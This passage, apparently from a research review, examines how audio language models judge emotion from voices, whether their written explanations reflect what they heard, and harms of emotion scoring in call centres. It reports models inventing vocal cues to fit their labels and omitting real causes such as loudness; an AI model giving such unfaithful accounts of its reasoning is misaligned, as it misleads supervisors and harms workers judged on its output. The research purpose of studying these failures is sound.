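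The irritation in the voices was mild. Ten human listeners called 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones frustrated, so they were right 65.3% of the time. The models did much better with strong emotion. Seven of the eight labelled at least 73% of RAVDESS's intensely angry clips frustrated, but Muse Spark 1.3 labelled only 21% that way. The main result therefore concerns mild frustration in synthetic speech, and real speakers may sound different. Still, a worker paid to sound helpful is more likely to show mild irritation than to shout.

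The voice did make some difference when the words expressed frustration. Some models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave more weight to the frustrated voice in the clips where it sounded most agitated. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models use tone only after the words have raised the possibility of frustration.

In the two models whose internals could be examined, the difference between the voices was detectable in the audio encoder but weakened as processing approached the answer. Peng and Nuchged found an extreme case of a model underusing the voice. When asked to tell questions from statements, DeSTA2.5-Audio labelled every recording a statement unless the prompt described the intonation in words.

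### Written text against sound

Many systems receive a written transcript along with the recording, which may make them rely even more on the words. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, changed one detail in each transcript, such as "three cats" to "five cats", and told models to answer from the recording. GPT-4o followed the false transcript in 23.2% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 16.6%. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, so that both sources were written, the figures fell to 0.9% and 1.6%. These are older models, and the test concerned facts rather than emotion, but the comparison suggests that models rely more on writing than on sound even when both contain the same information.

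How often Gemini followed the false transcript depended heavily on the prompt. In English and Japanese tests, it did so 19% of the time with the usual warning that the transcript might contain errors, but only 3.8% of the time when told that someone had deliberately corrupted it. Asking Gemini to transcribe the recording first raised the rate to 33%, which is a reason to be cautious about emotion prompts that begin by asking for a transcript.

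Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, extended this kind of test to emotion, sarcasm and the speaker's sex. When the text contradicted the voice, six open models followed the text 78% of the time on average. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, found that text suppresses the audio information inside a model without erasing it, and that copying later audio activity back into earlier layers reduced the problem. Banerjee and colleagues couldn't reproduce this improvement. In their version of the original task, the copying helped on 14 of 300 items and hurt on 12. They think this may be because they used a different speech generator.

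### Natural mismatches

Most of these conflicts are artificial. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) instead looks for mismatches in existing recordings. Jing and Laban place the words on scales of valence, arousal and dominance by averaging published ratings of each word, and use a speech model to place the voice on the same scales. If the words were at (0.4, 0.0, 0.2) and the voice at (−0.2, 0.6, 0.4), the distance between them would be √(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.2²), or about 0.87. They then fit two overlapping bell curves to the distances, one for closely matched clips and one for mismatched clips. A clip's score is the probability that it belongs to the mismatched group.

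OpenAI's GPT-audio made more errors on speech with higher mismatch scores. When the model had both the transcript and the audio, each standard deviation of mismatch multiplied the odds of an error by 1.25 for acted speech, 1.15 for scripted television dialogue and 1.20 for spontaneous online monologues. An increase of one standard deviation would therefore raise a 40% error rate to between 43% and 45%.

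To check whether the score matches what listeners notice, two people per collection judged 180 acted clips and 120 clips from each of the other collections. Their judgements tended to follow the score, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.65. But the two people judging each collection often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.46 for the acted clips and alphas of 0.42 and 0.45 for the others, so their judgements can't establish what listeners in general would call a mismatch.

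The link with errors is also fragile. It disappeared for television dialogue when Jing and Laban used a different model to rate the voices. For the monologues, it didn't appear in the other two model families they tested, and nearly disappeared for GPT-audio when they counted unusable replies as errors.

Jing and Laban argue that models don't simply ignore the voice. If they did, a mismatch would do no more harm with audio than without it. Their results support this argument only for acted speech. In the monologues, mismatch multiplied the odds of an error by 1.22 when GPT-audio had only the transcript, slightly more than with the audio. In television dialogue, the difference between the two conditions wasn't significant. Adding audio also raised GPT-audio's accuracy on acted speech from 81% to 91% with one of the two prompts, which is more direct evidence that it used the voice. But a model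 can use the voice badly. GLM-4-Voice, for example, changed more than a third of its answers when it received the audio but became no more accurate.

### Is it sensible to rely on the words?

It makes sense for a model to give more weight to words than to prosody when the goal is to infer felt emotion and people are describing their thoughts and feelings. Words predicted Texan students' reported feelings better than prosody did. A model that ignored "I've been miserable all week" because the speaker sounded cheerful would miss the best evidence of how the speaker felt.

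The policy works less well when people say little. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* cites evidence that sound carries more than ten times as much information about emotion and sarcasm as text does when the only context is a single sentence. A call-centre worker may say "I'll check that again for you" dozens of times a day, so you can't tell from the words whether the worker is irritated or patient.

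Evidence from real phone calls partly supports both sides. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) asked five models to identify frustration in 714 patient turns from 30 calls with an automated caller. The caller is run by Ufonia, which employs most of the researchers. When given the same instruction for audio and transcript, no model did reliably better with one than with the other, so using the transcript instead of the audio did little harm to performance on average.

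But about 59% of patients' turns in the company's calls were only one or two words long. Annotators, who could listen to the surrounding conversation, heard frustration in one patient's "Some of the time" but not in another's. When given transcripts, each model detected only 3 or 4 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 23 from audio when prompted to attend to delivery, but it also flagged 77 one-word turns that weren't frustrated, so fewer than a quarter of the turns it flagged were correct. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash detected 4 with the same prompt. A call centre therefore can't assume that a model update will improve its software's use of the voice.

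Whether a model should rely on words also depends on the question. In Luo and colleagues' test, the models had to judge the voice alone, so answering from the words was a mistake. But if a supervisor asks only whether a customer is likely to be annoyed, the software can reasonably use what the worker said.

When a model relies on the words but cites the tone, its explanation is wrong. Suppose the worker says calmly, "As I've already told you, the parcel left on Monday", and the software answers "angry" because of the first five words. If it cites those words, the supervisor can decide whether they were rude and suggest a different phrase. If it cites a loud, high-pitched voice instead, the supervisor may give the worker useless advice about volume.

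## Do written explanations match what the model heard and used?

An audio language model learns from examples to write explanations such as "because the voice is loud and high-pitched". Reasons from human listeners are scarce, because the people who label emotion datasets normally record which emotion they heard but not why, so developers usually have another language model write the reasons.

### Reasons written to fit a label

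The simplest method is to have a text model write the explanations. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, gave Gemma 2 the transcript of each recording and its emotion label, and asked it to explain the label. They then trained an audio language model to produce both the label and the explanation from the recording. Its average score on three tests of emotion and sentiment was 58 out of 100, compared with 38 after training on labels alone. But Gemma never received the audio, so it could only guess at the tone of voice. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the explanations describe the sound.

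In *Reasoning Beyond Majority Vote* (2025), the teacher model, Qwen2.5-Omni, receives the recording, its transcript and the reference label. It then writes a reason that covers both the words and the voice without naming the emotion. A student model, Qwen2-Audio, learns to reproduce a fixed sequence of transcript, emotion and reason. Training rewards it for making each next word of that sequence more probable. If the teacher's reason cites a high pitch, the student is rewarded for citing a high pitch, whether or not the recording has one.

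A language model generates its reply word by word, so if it states the emotion before the reason, the words of the reason can't have influenced the emotion. The reason could still be faithful, since people can also decide first and explain correctly afterwards, but the training doesn't check whether it is.

The published examples describe the sound only tentatively. The pitch "might be a bit higher" in an angry clip, and the tone "might be low and slow" in a sad one. Someone who had read only the transcript and the emotion label could have written these descriptions.

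A teacher model that is given the label can argue for whichever label it gets. Suppose three of five annotators heard the call-centre worker's sentence as angry and two as neutral. Asked to explain "angry", the teacher might mention the raised pitch. Asked to explain "neutral", it might mention the steady pace. Both descriptions could be accurate, but we still wouldn't know why the annotators voted as they did. In IEMOCAP, they could even have been responding to something they saw on the video. The student model then learns to imitate these explanations, which never described how the student itself reaches a label.

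Reasons can still be useful in training. Adding them raised Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 on podcast speech from 30.1% to 36.1% when the model answered in its own words, and from 26.8% to 30.6% when it chose from a list. Learning to write reasons can therefore change which labels a model gives, but these gains don't show whether the reason next to a particular label names what produced that label.

*Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) finds that audio models often reason from a textual substitute for the sound rather than from the sound itself, and attributes this to training on reasoning generated by text models.

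### Rewarding the reasoning

For *EmotionThinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate the pitch, energy, speed and intonation of about 200 hours of emotional speech and to mark the stressed words. They gave these measurements to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with the transcript and the true emotion label, and it wrote 35,000 explanations. They told it to explain the label but to assume that it did not know the label, so that the conclusion would seem to emerge from the evidence. The explanations are probably more accurate than ones written from a transcript alone, but they are still justifications of a known answer presented as inferences.

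The researchers also trained their model, which is based on Qwen2.5-Omni, to recognise prosody. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 75% at naming a recording's pitch level, and from 28% to 69% at naming its energy level. This is progress towards accurate descriptions, because a model that can't tell high pitch from low can only guess when it cites pitch as a reason.

Next came reinforcement learning. The model generated eight responses to each recording, with the reasoning before the label. A formula scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely:

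reward = 0.3 × format + 1.0 × correct label + 0.5 × trust × reasoning quality

The format score is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the right places, and 0 otherwise. For reasoning quality, a separate model gives four ratings from 1 to 5: how well the reasoning fits the facts of the recording, how convincingly it connects the cues to the emotion, how many relevant cues it covers, and how well it is written. If the four count equally, ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 5 average 4, which becomes 4 / 5 = 0.8. With trust at 1, a correct label with this reasoning scores 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.7, and a wrong label with perfect reasoning scores 0.3 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.8.

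The trust factor is meant to stop the model from learning to write persuasive reasons for wrong answers. It stays at 1 as long as the correct responses to a recording have an average reasoning score at least as high as that of the wrong ones. If the wrong responses averaged 0.9 and the correct ones 0.6, trust would fall to e^(0.6 − 0.9), or about 0.74.

A response can earn the full reward even if the cues it cites had no effect on the label. To reward faithfulness, the formula would need a term that measures whether the label changes when something else is changed, such as the loudness of the recording or the word "loud" in the reasoning.

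EmotionThinker averaged 68.9% accuracy over four datasets, compared with 50.8% for the original Qwen2.5-Omni. Wang and colleagues' comparison of training methods is more informative about the explanations. After the prosody training, imitating GPT-4o's reasons raised the explanation score by 0.37 points out of 5 but accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only format and correct labels raised accuracy by 10.3 percentage points but the explanation score by only 0.04. The full method improved both. A model can evidently learn to write better-rated reasons without giving much better answers, which would be surprising if its answers depended closely on the quality of its reasons.

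### What graders can tell

GPT-4o scored the explanations, giving EmotionThinker 3.98 out of 5 and the original Qwen2.5-Omni 2.87. It was given the measured cues, so it could detect when a response called a low voice high. But it had also written the training explanations and the examples used to train the rating model, so a high score partly reflects resemblance to its own writing. Four human reviewers, who rated 20 explanations from each of five models, also put EmotionThinker first, at 4.4 against 3.5 for Qwen2.5-Omni, so that resemblance is unlikely to fully explain EmotionThinker's lead. Still, neither GPT-4o nor the reviewers could tell how a model had reached its label.

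Wang and colleagues print the explanations that a dozen models gave for one recording, in which a young woman says "I just stood in this line for an hour". The dataset label is "sad". According to the reference explanation, her pitch was low and her energy and speed were normal.

| Model | How it described the voice | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| EmotionThinker | low pitch, low energy, normal speed | frustration or irritation |
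| Phi-4-Multimodal | high pitch, high energy, fast | anger |
| Qwen2-Audio | light and high-pitched | confusion |
| MiniCPM-O | level pitch, low energy, normal speed | contempt |
| DIVA | flat, monotone, slow and deliberate | frustration |
| MERaLiON2 | raised tone, faster, more energy | frustration |

Each description suits its emotion, so a reader who couldn't play the recording might accept any of them. DIVA and MERaLiON2 even named the same emotion while describing the voice in nearly opposite ways. The researchers chose this single example to show off their own model, EmotionThinker, and even it got the energy wrong. But the example shows how easily a model can make up a description of the voice to match its answer.

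Raters who can play the recording also often accept the model's explanations. For *Reasoning Beyond Majority Vote*, ten lab members listened to 32 clips and accepted or rejected the model's label and reason together. They accepted 72.5% when the label matched the dataset's and 65.6% when it didn't. Some of the mismatched labels were probably reasonable. In one clip, three annotators had voted for neutral and two for sad, and nine of the ten raters preferred the model's "sad" with its reason. This is a good reason not to treat the majority label as the only correct answer. But the raters were judging plausibility, meaning whether the label and reason sounded right together.

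Researchers sometimes call ratings of an explanation's quality "faithfulness". Four people rated reasoning from *VowelPrompt* (2026), a system that describes in text the prosody of individual vowels, at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for an earlier system. The paper calls this higher "reasoning faithfulness", although the raters scored how coherent the text was and how well it was grounded in the prosody.

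Automatic scores can have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) average six measures of reasoning about general audio, including whether the sounds a model lists resemble the recording and whether each step follows from the last. They call reasoning "decoration" if it has no causal effect on the answer, which is the failure the supervisor should worry about. But they infer this from high accuracy combined with low reasoning scores. One measure tests whether each step makes the correct answer more predictable to a separate small language model, which shows whether the text points towards the answer. They would have to change the text and run the model under test again to find out whether it used the text.

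### From sound to reason, and from reason to answer

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, distinguish two requirements for a trustworthy explanation. The cues it cites should come from the recording, and the model's answer should depend on those cues.

Either link can fail without the other. The call-centre software might describe a quiet voice as loud and then answer "angry" because of that description, in which case the second link holds but the stated reason is false. Or it might correctly describe a voice as loud but base its label on the speaker's words, in which case the description is irrelevant to the label.

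*SonicBench* (2026) gives an example of the first failure. A model asked to compare the reverberation of two sounds answered correctly when it replied at once. When it reasoned first, it invented acoustic details that contradicted the recording and used them to reach the wrong answer. A test that only compared its reasoning with its answer would have found nothing wrong.

Common training rewards don't prevent a model from inventing a vocal cue and basing its answer on it. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) lists rewards for a correct final answer and for consistency between the reasoning and the answer, but an answer based on an invented cue can still be consistent with the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding only the answer lets a model reach it without attending to the audio.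 Its method derives grading criteria for each recording from the sound itself, which at least addresses whether the explanation matches the audio.

Research on other tasks suggests how a model can name cues without detecting them. *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) describes a model that scores language learners' speech. Its explanations agreed well with its own scores for whole sentences but often failed to locate the errors. In one case, it reported a slight error in "the second letter" of "troops", which describes spelling rather than sound. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes a model trained to name the facial movements behind an emotion. When researchers deleted one movement from the model's internal representation, the text stopped naming it only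 6% of the time. The model had learned which movements usually go together and which go with each label. A voice model trained on teacher-written reasons could similarly learn that "angry" goes with "loud" and "loud" with "high-pitched".

### Silent recordings and edited reasoning

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, tested both links in Qwen2.5-Omni and in a version of Audio Flamingo 3 trained to reason. They told the models to think step by step before answering multiple-choice questions, and one of their sets of 500 questions was about emotion.

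To test the link from sound to explanation, they damaged the recordings. They added noise, silenced random chunks, or mixed in a synthetic voice that repeated either the correct answer or a wrong one. Another language model then compared the new reasoning with the original on a scale from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). These are the averages for the emotion questions:

| Change to the recording | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
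|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 4.22 | 4.05 |
| 20% silenced | 4.04 | 3.45 |
| Noise with 100 times the power of the recording | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Complete silence | 3.10 | 2.64 |
| Voice repeating the correct answer | 3.55 | 2.88 |
| Voice repeating a wrong answer | 2.99 | 2.49 |

If a model's reasons came from the recording, they should change completely when the recording is silent. Ideally, the model would respond that there is nothing to hear, which would get a low score. Across the tests, Qwen2.5-Omni often did this, while Audio Flamingo 3 often kept describing sounds that weren't there. Audio Flamingo 3's score of 3.10 suggests that its reasoning about emotion also kept some of its original meaning without a voice to base it on.

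An average score near 3 could mean that all the explanations partly resemble the originals, or that some are near-copies and others contradict them. Explanations of emotion also share stock phrases about tone and pitch, so even explanations of two unrelated recordings might score well above 1. Mousavi and colleagues don't report scores for unrelated recordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the original reasoning survived. The models did make at least some use of the sound, since their reasoning stayed much closer to the original when only a fifth of the recording was missing.

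A wrong answer spoken over the recording changed the reasoning slightly more than deleting the whole recording did, even though the added voice was no louder than the original. On questions about animal sounds, the added voice cut Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from about 75% to about 25%. This fits the evidence from LISTEN and similar tests that such models rely heavily on words. In the call centre, a colleague at the next desk saying "she's angry" might affect both the model's label and the reasons it gives.

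To test whether the answers depended on the explanations, the researchers kept the recording the same and edited the model's reasoning before it gave its final answer. They cut off the end, inserted mistakes, replaced words with meaningless filler, or paraphrased the text. Paraphrasing hardly changed the answers. The other edits changed them more often when they damaged more of the reasoning. The answers therefore depended on the reasoning, since cutting it short would have made little difference if the models had already settled on their answers. However, the reasoning was often poorly connected to the audio.

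But the answers may have depended on only part of the written reasoning, which often ends with something close to the answer, such as "this suggests frustration". Cutting or corrupting that sentence could change the answer even if the model did not use the earlier remarks about pitch. A more specific test would remove any statement of the conclusion, change only "high-pitched" to "low-pitched", and check whether "angry" became less likely.

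### Giving a model the right cues

Tsangko and colleagues came closer to that test by adding descriptions of acoustic cues to Audio Flamingo 3's prompt. They kept the recording the same, so any change in the answers had to come from the added text.

Adding correct descriptions to the prompt raised recall by 0.022, but even completely random ones raised it by 0.005. So a small part of the gain came from having any cue words in the prompt, and the other 0.017 or so depended on the words being correct. Recall fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the descriptions with random ones. The descriptions also helped Qwen2.5-Omni, whose recall rose from 0.541 to 0.582.

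These results show that a model can use a stated cue. They also suggest that the model wasn't getting everything it could from the recording, because in principle it could have heard everything in the descriptions for itself. But even with reversed descriptions, the model did no worse than with audio alone, so the call-centre software probably wouldn't simply accept a prompt that described a loud worker as quiet.

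Tsangko and colleagues supplied the cues in the prompts, so their experiment doesn't test explanations that a model writes itself. It is also hard to compare with Mousavi and colleagues' finding that damaged reasoning changed the answers a lot. A model may treat text in its own reasoning differently from text in a prompt. Or it may rely more on the conclusion in its reasoning than on the cues that precede it, and Tsangko and colleagues' prompts contained no conclusion.

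A model can also detect a cue without using it. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* tested seven models on recordings of people who read neutral sentences aloud, some of them with a hand in ice water. When the models had to tell pain from no pain by the voice alone, they did no better than chance. When the speakers stated their pain rating, the same models got 89% to nearly 100% right. The stronger models recognised most large changes in the relevant acoustic cues when asked about them directly, but they still couldn't infer pain. Adding the cue values to the prompt as text raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points when the models compared two recordings of the same speaker. So a model that correctly answers "yes" when asked whether the worker's voice is loud may not have used the loudness when it chose the label.

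### A cause the explanations left out

An explanation can also fail by leaving something out. Huo and colleagues showed this with models that judge the quality of synthetic speech. Although the task was not emotion recognition, the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

Researchers took 80 synthetic sentences and made a second version of each that was 6 decibels louder, about twice the amplitude, but otherwise identical, so the speech itself was no better. Five models then chose the better version of each pair, hearing the clips in both orders. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the models averaged 0.578 in favour of the louder clip, and all five leaned that way. Human listeners had a stronger preference for the louder clip, at 0.612.

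The researchers searched the explanations of one model, UniSRM, for words about loudness. Words such as "loud" and "volume" never appeared, and technical terms such as "amplitude" or "level" appeared in 0.94% of explanations. Every explanation contained general terms such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality". UniSRM's preference for the louder clip was 0.575, which means the louder clip won about 15 percentage points more often than it lost. Loudness must have changed at least 7 or 8 verdicts in every 100 to produce that gap, even if every change turned a loss into a win, yet fewer than one explanation in 100 mentioned it.

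Counting words is a crude method because an explanation might refer to loudness indirectly, for example by calling the louder clip "clearer". The audit of loudness words also covered only one model. Huo and colleagues limit their conclusion to what a user can read, but that is what matters to someone trying to find out why a verdict changed. A user who read all of UniSRM's explanations would have had almost no chance of discovering that volume affected its choices.

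A model can also name the right cues but misinterpret them. Another of the models compared a neutral and a sad reading of the same sentence by the same speaker. It described the sad reading as flat and slow with noticeable pauses, and rated its naturalness 2 out of 10, compared with 9 for the neutral one. Many sad voices have these features, but the model treated them as signs of a robotic voice.

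### Testing the sentence on the supervisor's screen

Suppose the engineer at the call centre wants to know whether "because the voice is loud and high-pitched" is a faithful and accurate reason for "angry". After checking that the voice really was loud and high-pitched for this worker, the engineer can make one change at a time and record what happens to the explanation and to the label:

| Change | Explanation should | "Angry" should |
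|---|---|---|
| Lower loudness and pitch to the worker's usual level | stop citing them | become less likely |
| Replace the recording with silence | report that there is no voice | disappear |
| Keep the tone but change the words | stay the same | stay about as likely |
| Add a quiet background voice that says "calm" | stay the same | stay about as likely |
| Change "loud and high-pitched" to "quiet and low-pitched" in the reasoning | (the engineer has set it) | become less likely |

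The first two changes test whether the explanation comes from the sound, and the first also tests whether the label comes from the sound. Changing the words or adding a voice can reveal causes that the explanation omits. If "I'll send that to you now" in the same tone of voice is no longer labelled angry, the words mattered and the explanation should have cited them. The last change tests whether the stated cues affect the answer. It works only if the software writes its reasons before the label, and the engineer would have to remove any sentence that reveals the label. If the reasons come after the label, the engineer can only check whether the two change together.

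Language models can give different answers to the same recording, so the engineer should repeat the tests on a few hundred sentences and also rerun the software on unchanged recordings. If "angry" disappears from 60 of 100 sentences after the engineer lowers the loudness and pitch, but from 55 after a rerun without changes, the edit has made little difference.

Failures should also affect what the supervisor does. If the engineer lowers the loudness and pitch and the explanation stops mentioning them, but the label stays "angry", the software described the voice correctly but didn't rely on that description. Advice to speak more softly wouldn't help the worker. If "angry" disappears but the software still describes the voice as loud and high-pitched, the label did depend on the voice, but the explanation is boilerplate and the supervisor should ignore it on the next call. If both the explanation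 and the label change as they should, and the other tests reveal no hidden cause, the supervisor can reasonably tell the worker that a softer, lower voice would probably have avoided the label.

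## What harm comes of inferring emotions and traits from voices?

Both correct and incorrect labels can harm the worker who said "I'll check that again for you". If the software wrongly labels the worker "angry", the worker may lose part of a bonus. If the label is correct, the supervisor learns of a feeling the worker had hidden from the customer. And if the software scores every call, the worker has to sound pleasant all day, even if nobody acts on the scores. More accurate software would make fewer mistakes, but it would also expose more feelings people want to keep private, and constant monitoring would be just as tiring.

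### Emotion scores at work

Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, describe a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers. They report that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance face constant voice recording. This typically includes sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a conversation is. They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that these scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. A worker with a possible bonus of £200 a month could lose up to £80 of it.

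The 81.3% refers to workers whose employers record them constantly, but some of those employers may not score emotion. The 40% is an upper limit, so a typical worker may lose much less. Union representatives also probably hear more from members with complaints than from satisfied ones.

It is also unclear whether the software uses the voice at all. Managers and suppliers usually told workers that it analysed only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubted this and worried that it might score tone. Many also suggested that it could penalise accents or disadvantage neurodivergent colleagues. Some workers had seen their scores fall without explanation after the software arrived. A worker who doesn't know whether a score depends on words or tone can't tell what to change.

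Employers have a reasonable case for scoring every call, because it removes the luck involved in judging workers on a small sample, as supervisors used to do. If 2 of a worker's 100 calls went badly and a supervisor listened to 5, there was about a 10% chance of hearing at least one of the bad ones. But if the software scores the worker's accent as irritation, it can repeat that error on every call, and the average will be wrong too.

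In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) read 86 US patent applications from 1998 to 2020 to learn what companies hope to do with such software. Speech was an input in 37 of them. In 23, the output could directly affect someone's employment, for example through a performance review. One application proposed that employers measure "stress, anger, disrespect" and similar things, and use the results when deciding whom to lay off. Forty-one applications did not describe the training data, so a reader couldn't check the common claim that the software revealed what workers felt.

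Companies have kept filing patent applications for inferring emotions from voices. The Irish Times' *workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) mentions an Amazon patent on tracking emotions by voice, one from Nvidia on inferring emotions from audio, and one from Meta on a wearable device that analyses its wearer's emotions from their voice and surroundings. Patent applications show what companies hope to do, but they aren't evidence that the technology is in use. Applicants write broadly to keep competitors out, and many of the inventions never become products.

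Some of the harms that Boyd and Andalibi foresee would occur even if the software made no mistakes. Service workers already have to manage their feelings as part of the job, which sociologists call emotional labour. Software that scores their tone would add to this work, because a tone that soothes a customer might score badly, and the worker would have to both soothe the customer and score well. One application proposed sending angry customers to the workers who handle anger best, so those workers would have to deal with angry customers more often. Others detected only anger or other negative emotions, so sounding irritated could count against a worker, but sounding kind would earn no credit.

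Boyd and Andalibi also imagine a worker who is annoyed with a manager but hides it and does the job well. If software reveals the annoyance, it creates a problem that the worker had avoided by being polite. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, call what is at stake "emotional privacy". These are predictions about possible systems, but Pannini and Benassi report that sentiment analysis already causes considerable stress in British call centres.

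### Whose voices does the software misjudge?

Software may also misjudge some groups more often than others. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, tested five audio language models on television dialogue in three languages, with seven possible emotions. For each language, this table gives a model's accuracy from speech alone and, in brackets, the difference between its accuracy for men and for women, in percentage points:

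| Model | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 44.3 (1.8) | 28.2 (3.3) | 27.5 (7.2) |
| Voxtral-Mini | 38.8 (7.9) | 45.7 (4.2) | 49.2 (1.4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1 (5.9) | 44.5 (3.0) | 40.1 (2.1) |
| Kimi-Audio | 54.8 (5.6) | 38.4 (2.1) | 26.7 (1.5) |
| Ultravox | 32.5 (0.5) | 25.6 (0.4) | 17.8 (1.8) |

Pang and colleagues don't report which sex the models misjudged more. Each test had only about 500 clips per sex, so a model that treated men and women equally could easily show a gap of up to 6 points between them by chance. Only two of the 15 gaps are clearly larger. The differences between languages are much bigger. Kimi-Audio was right about twice as often in English as in Japanese, so a company that tested it in English would badly overestimate how well it worked in Japanese.

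A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. Ultravox treated men and women almost equally in English and German, but it was wrong about most of them. When Pang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio with a penalty for unequal errors, the heaviest fixed penalty reduced their average measure of the gap from 5.0 to 2.5, but accuracy fell from 46% to 29%. A penalty that adjusted itself during training gave 54% accuracy but left the gap at 4.3.

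The gap between the sexes can also change direction. One method in *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) recognised anger 3 points better in men in one test and 13 points better in women in another. *Emo-bias* (2024) found that models trained on Chinese datasets tended to associate women's voices with positive emotion and men's with negative emotion, while models trained on English datasets showed no consistent pattern. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, reports that the compression used on phone lines degrades women's speech more than men's. A system that treats the sexes equally on studio recordings may therefore treat them unequally in a call centre.

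Accent is harder to study because people with different accents usually differ in other ways. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used voice cloning to put the same questions to three audio language models in six English accents, then compared the models' advice. When a language model judged pairs of answers without knowing the accents, answers to Eastern European voices lost 192 comparisons and won 142. Eighteen human raters also found them less helpful than answers to American voices. The advice was equally polite but less specific. Only one man and one woman supplied the voices for each accent, so the difference may come from those individuals rather than their accents.

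This experiment didn't involve emotion labels, but it is relevant to explanations. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked the models to name the speaker's accent, the models were right 19% of the time, barely better than guessing, and answered "US English" in 171 of 180 cases. So a model's output may vary with an accent that the model can't name. If the call-centre software had this problem, we couldn't expect its written explanation to mention the accent.

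Scoring the transcript instead of the voice would remove the accent but not the dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion software on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in General American English and 60% of tweets with many features of African American English. Three African American speakers of the dialect decided which tweets in the second group were angry. Because there were so few of them and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Swearing seems to be part of the cause, since it influenced the software and annotators from outside the community more than it influenced speakers of the dialect. Call-centre workers presumably swear less than the people who wrote these tweets, though their customers may swear as much.

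Researchers know less about age. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a review in which only 5 of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026), Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues recorded French speakers doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant. Models trained on older adults to recognise labels such as "frustrated" and "relaxed" did no better than chance on young adults. Results were inconclusive for models trained on young adults and tested on older adults.

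Models did better across ages when they predicted appraisals, such as how pleasant a situation seemed to someone or how well they could cope with it, than when they predicted emotion labels. This fits Scherer's view that appraisals underlie emotions. But the models used faces and words as well as voices, so we can't tell how much of the failure with labels came from the voice. The models also judged older people better than younger ones, even when trained on both, so software doesn't always work worst for older people.

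People with speech disorders face a more obvious disadvantage. For *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database* (2023), Zhu, Duan and colleagues recorded 39 Chinese patients with dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, and 29 people without it. Everyone expressed happy, sad, angry and neutral emotions. Software recognised 78% of the emotions in the comparison group's speech but only 60% in the patients'. *Empowering Dysarthric Speech* (2024) notes that dysarthric speech may lack the usual changes in pitch and intonation. A listener who knows the speaker can allow for this, but software that labels a flat voice as sad or bored will repeatedly mislabel that speaker's emotions.

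Other errors begin before the software infers any emotion. Lin and colleagues point out that systems use the length of a pause to decide when someone has finished speaking. A system may therefore cut off a person who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. If the call-centre software did this to the worker, it would score only a fragment, and its explanation might describe that fragment accurately without showing that the rest was missing.

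### What else does a voice give away?

A recording made to detect anger also carries information about the speaker's body and background. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni correctly identified whether a voice was male or female 98.3% of the time. It identified accent correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Age is somewhere in between. In 2023 Felix Burkhardt and colleagues trained a speech encoder to estimate age, and its estimates were off by 7 to 11 years on average, depending on the dataset. That is accurate enough to tell most 25-year-olds from most 65-year-olds, but not to tell a 45-year-old from a 50-year-old.

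Illness can affect the voice too. Up to 90% of people with Parkinson's disease have a form of dysarthria. In *Identification of Hypokinetic Dysarthria Using Acoustic Analysis of Poem Recitation*, Mucha, Galaz and colleagues (2022) detected 83% of cases using two features of the voice, one for imprecise articulation and one for voice quality. The speakers recited a poem, which makes recordings easier to compare than ordinary calls. The features correlated only modestly with patients' clinical condition, so they would be a poor guide to how ill someone was.

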